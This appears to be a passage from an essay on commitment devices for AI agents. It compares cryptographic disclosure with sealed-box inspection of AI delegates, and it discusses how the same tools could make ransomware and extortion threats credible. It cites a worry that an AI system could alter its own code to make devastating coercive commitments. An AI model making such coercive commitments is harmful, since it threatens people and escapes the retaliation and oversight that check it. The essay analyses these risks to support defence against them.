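Cryptography lets a company prove selected facts. It can combine each item in its records with a random number, publish a hash of the result, and later reveal only the items it chooses, along with their random numbers. The random number stops others from checking guesses about a hidden item against its hash. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can also show that the hidden rules never allow more than 5 to go to new payees, without revealing who the existing payees are.

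This suits an action gate, whose rules are short and exact, but is much less useful for showing how a language model will respond to threats. A sealed box allows a broader inspection. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, AI agents place copies of themselves in a secure environment where the copies can read each other's code but can't act outside it. The copies report only what the agents' commitments lead them to do. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

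Secure hardware of the kind used for remote attestation could serve as the box. A counterparty's testing program could send thousands of threats to a copy of the delegate, and the box would release only "pass" or "fail".

| | Selective cryptographic disclosure | Inspection in a sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows best | Exact rules, limits and credentials | How a model responds to tests |
| What the counterparty must trust | The mathematics and the checking program | The hardware and whoever has physical access to it |
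| How secrets may leak | Harmless facts reveal more when combined | Answers to repeated tests reveal hidden details |
| Whether it works for strangers | Yes, the company can publish one proof for everyone | Only if they accept a test that someone else ran |

One-word answers can reveal a secret if the counterparty can ask enough questions. A supplier that starts with "Would you pay more than 500?" and keeps halving the range needs ten questions to narrow a maximum price between 0 and 1,000 to a range of less than 1. The company therefore has to approve each test and limit how often anyone can run it. It should also run the test privately first, because a threatener who saw a "fail" would learn that the delegate can give in.

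Secure multi-party computation could replace the box. It lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without revealing them to each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention this method and privacy-preserving smart contracts as possible ways to implement their scheme. They stress that current AI systems and human institutions lack the transparency and the ability to make commitments that it requires. Independently developed agents might not understand each other's commitments.

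Ordinary blockchains are more developed but have their own problems. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, notes that cryptographic devices already coordinate software agents where large sums are at stake, but lists privacy, integrity and strategic behaviour by users or mediators among the limits of existing commitment devices. Strategic mediators matter for timing as well as secrecy, because whoever orders the entries may be able to decide who committed first.

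### The same tools can serve extortionists

Anything that makes a refusal credible may also make a threat credible. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Suppose the data is worth 300 to the victim and the attacker demands 100. If the victim sees only a 25% chance of getting the data back, it expects to recover 75, so it doesn't pay. If a smart contract automatically releases the decryption key on payment, paying becomes worthwhile, and the attacker gains without making its threat any more severe.

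Kokotajlo fears that AI will make such problems worse. A system could make a devastating commitment by changing its code, others might find the commitment easier to believe, and victims might find it harder to retaliate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* is more hopeful and expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but it warns that greater ability doesn't automatically solve bargaining problems, because the other side becomes more capable too.

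To favour cooperation over coercion, Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that others can record how they behave. An extortionist could also build a reputation, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment afterwards. They also recommend limiting where AI agents can make commitments and keeping people involved when the stakes are high.

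Banning every commitment to cause harm would go too far. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* explains that agents need some ability to punish others in order to uphold social norms. DiGiovanni and Clifton's agreements also rely on punishment, because an agent that breaks the terms must expect to do worse.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. A device that required the victim's consent would be useless for most extortion. But a company needs to adopt its refusal policy without the threateners' consent, so limiting everyone to multilateral devices would also take away the company's protection.

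A better distinction is that a company's gate only has to control the company's own money, while a threatener's device has to control a working attack on someone else. The company can fix the weakness the attack exploits, and the police can seize the computers. A hosting service could allow contracts that lock up their owner's money and reject those that trigger damage to others. Ransomware contracts would be harder to recognise, because a contract that releases a key on payment looks much like an ordinary sale.

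Defenders also have an advantage when a tool requires its users to identify themselves. A company can publish its name, its gate and its bank's confirmation, but an extortionist that did so would help the police find it. This advantage largely disappears if the tools work equally well for anonymous users. The company can still bind itself before it knows who will threaten it, but an extortionist can also prepare its attack software in advance.
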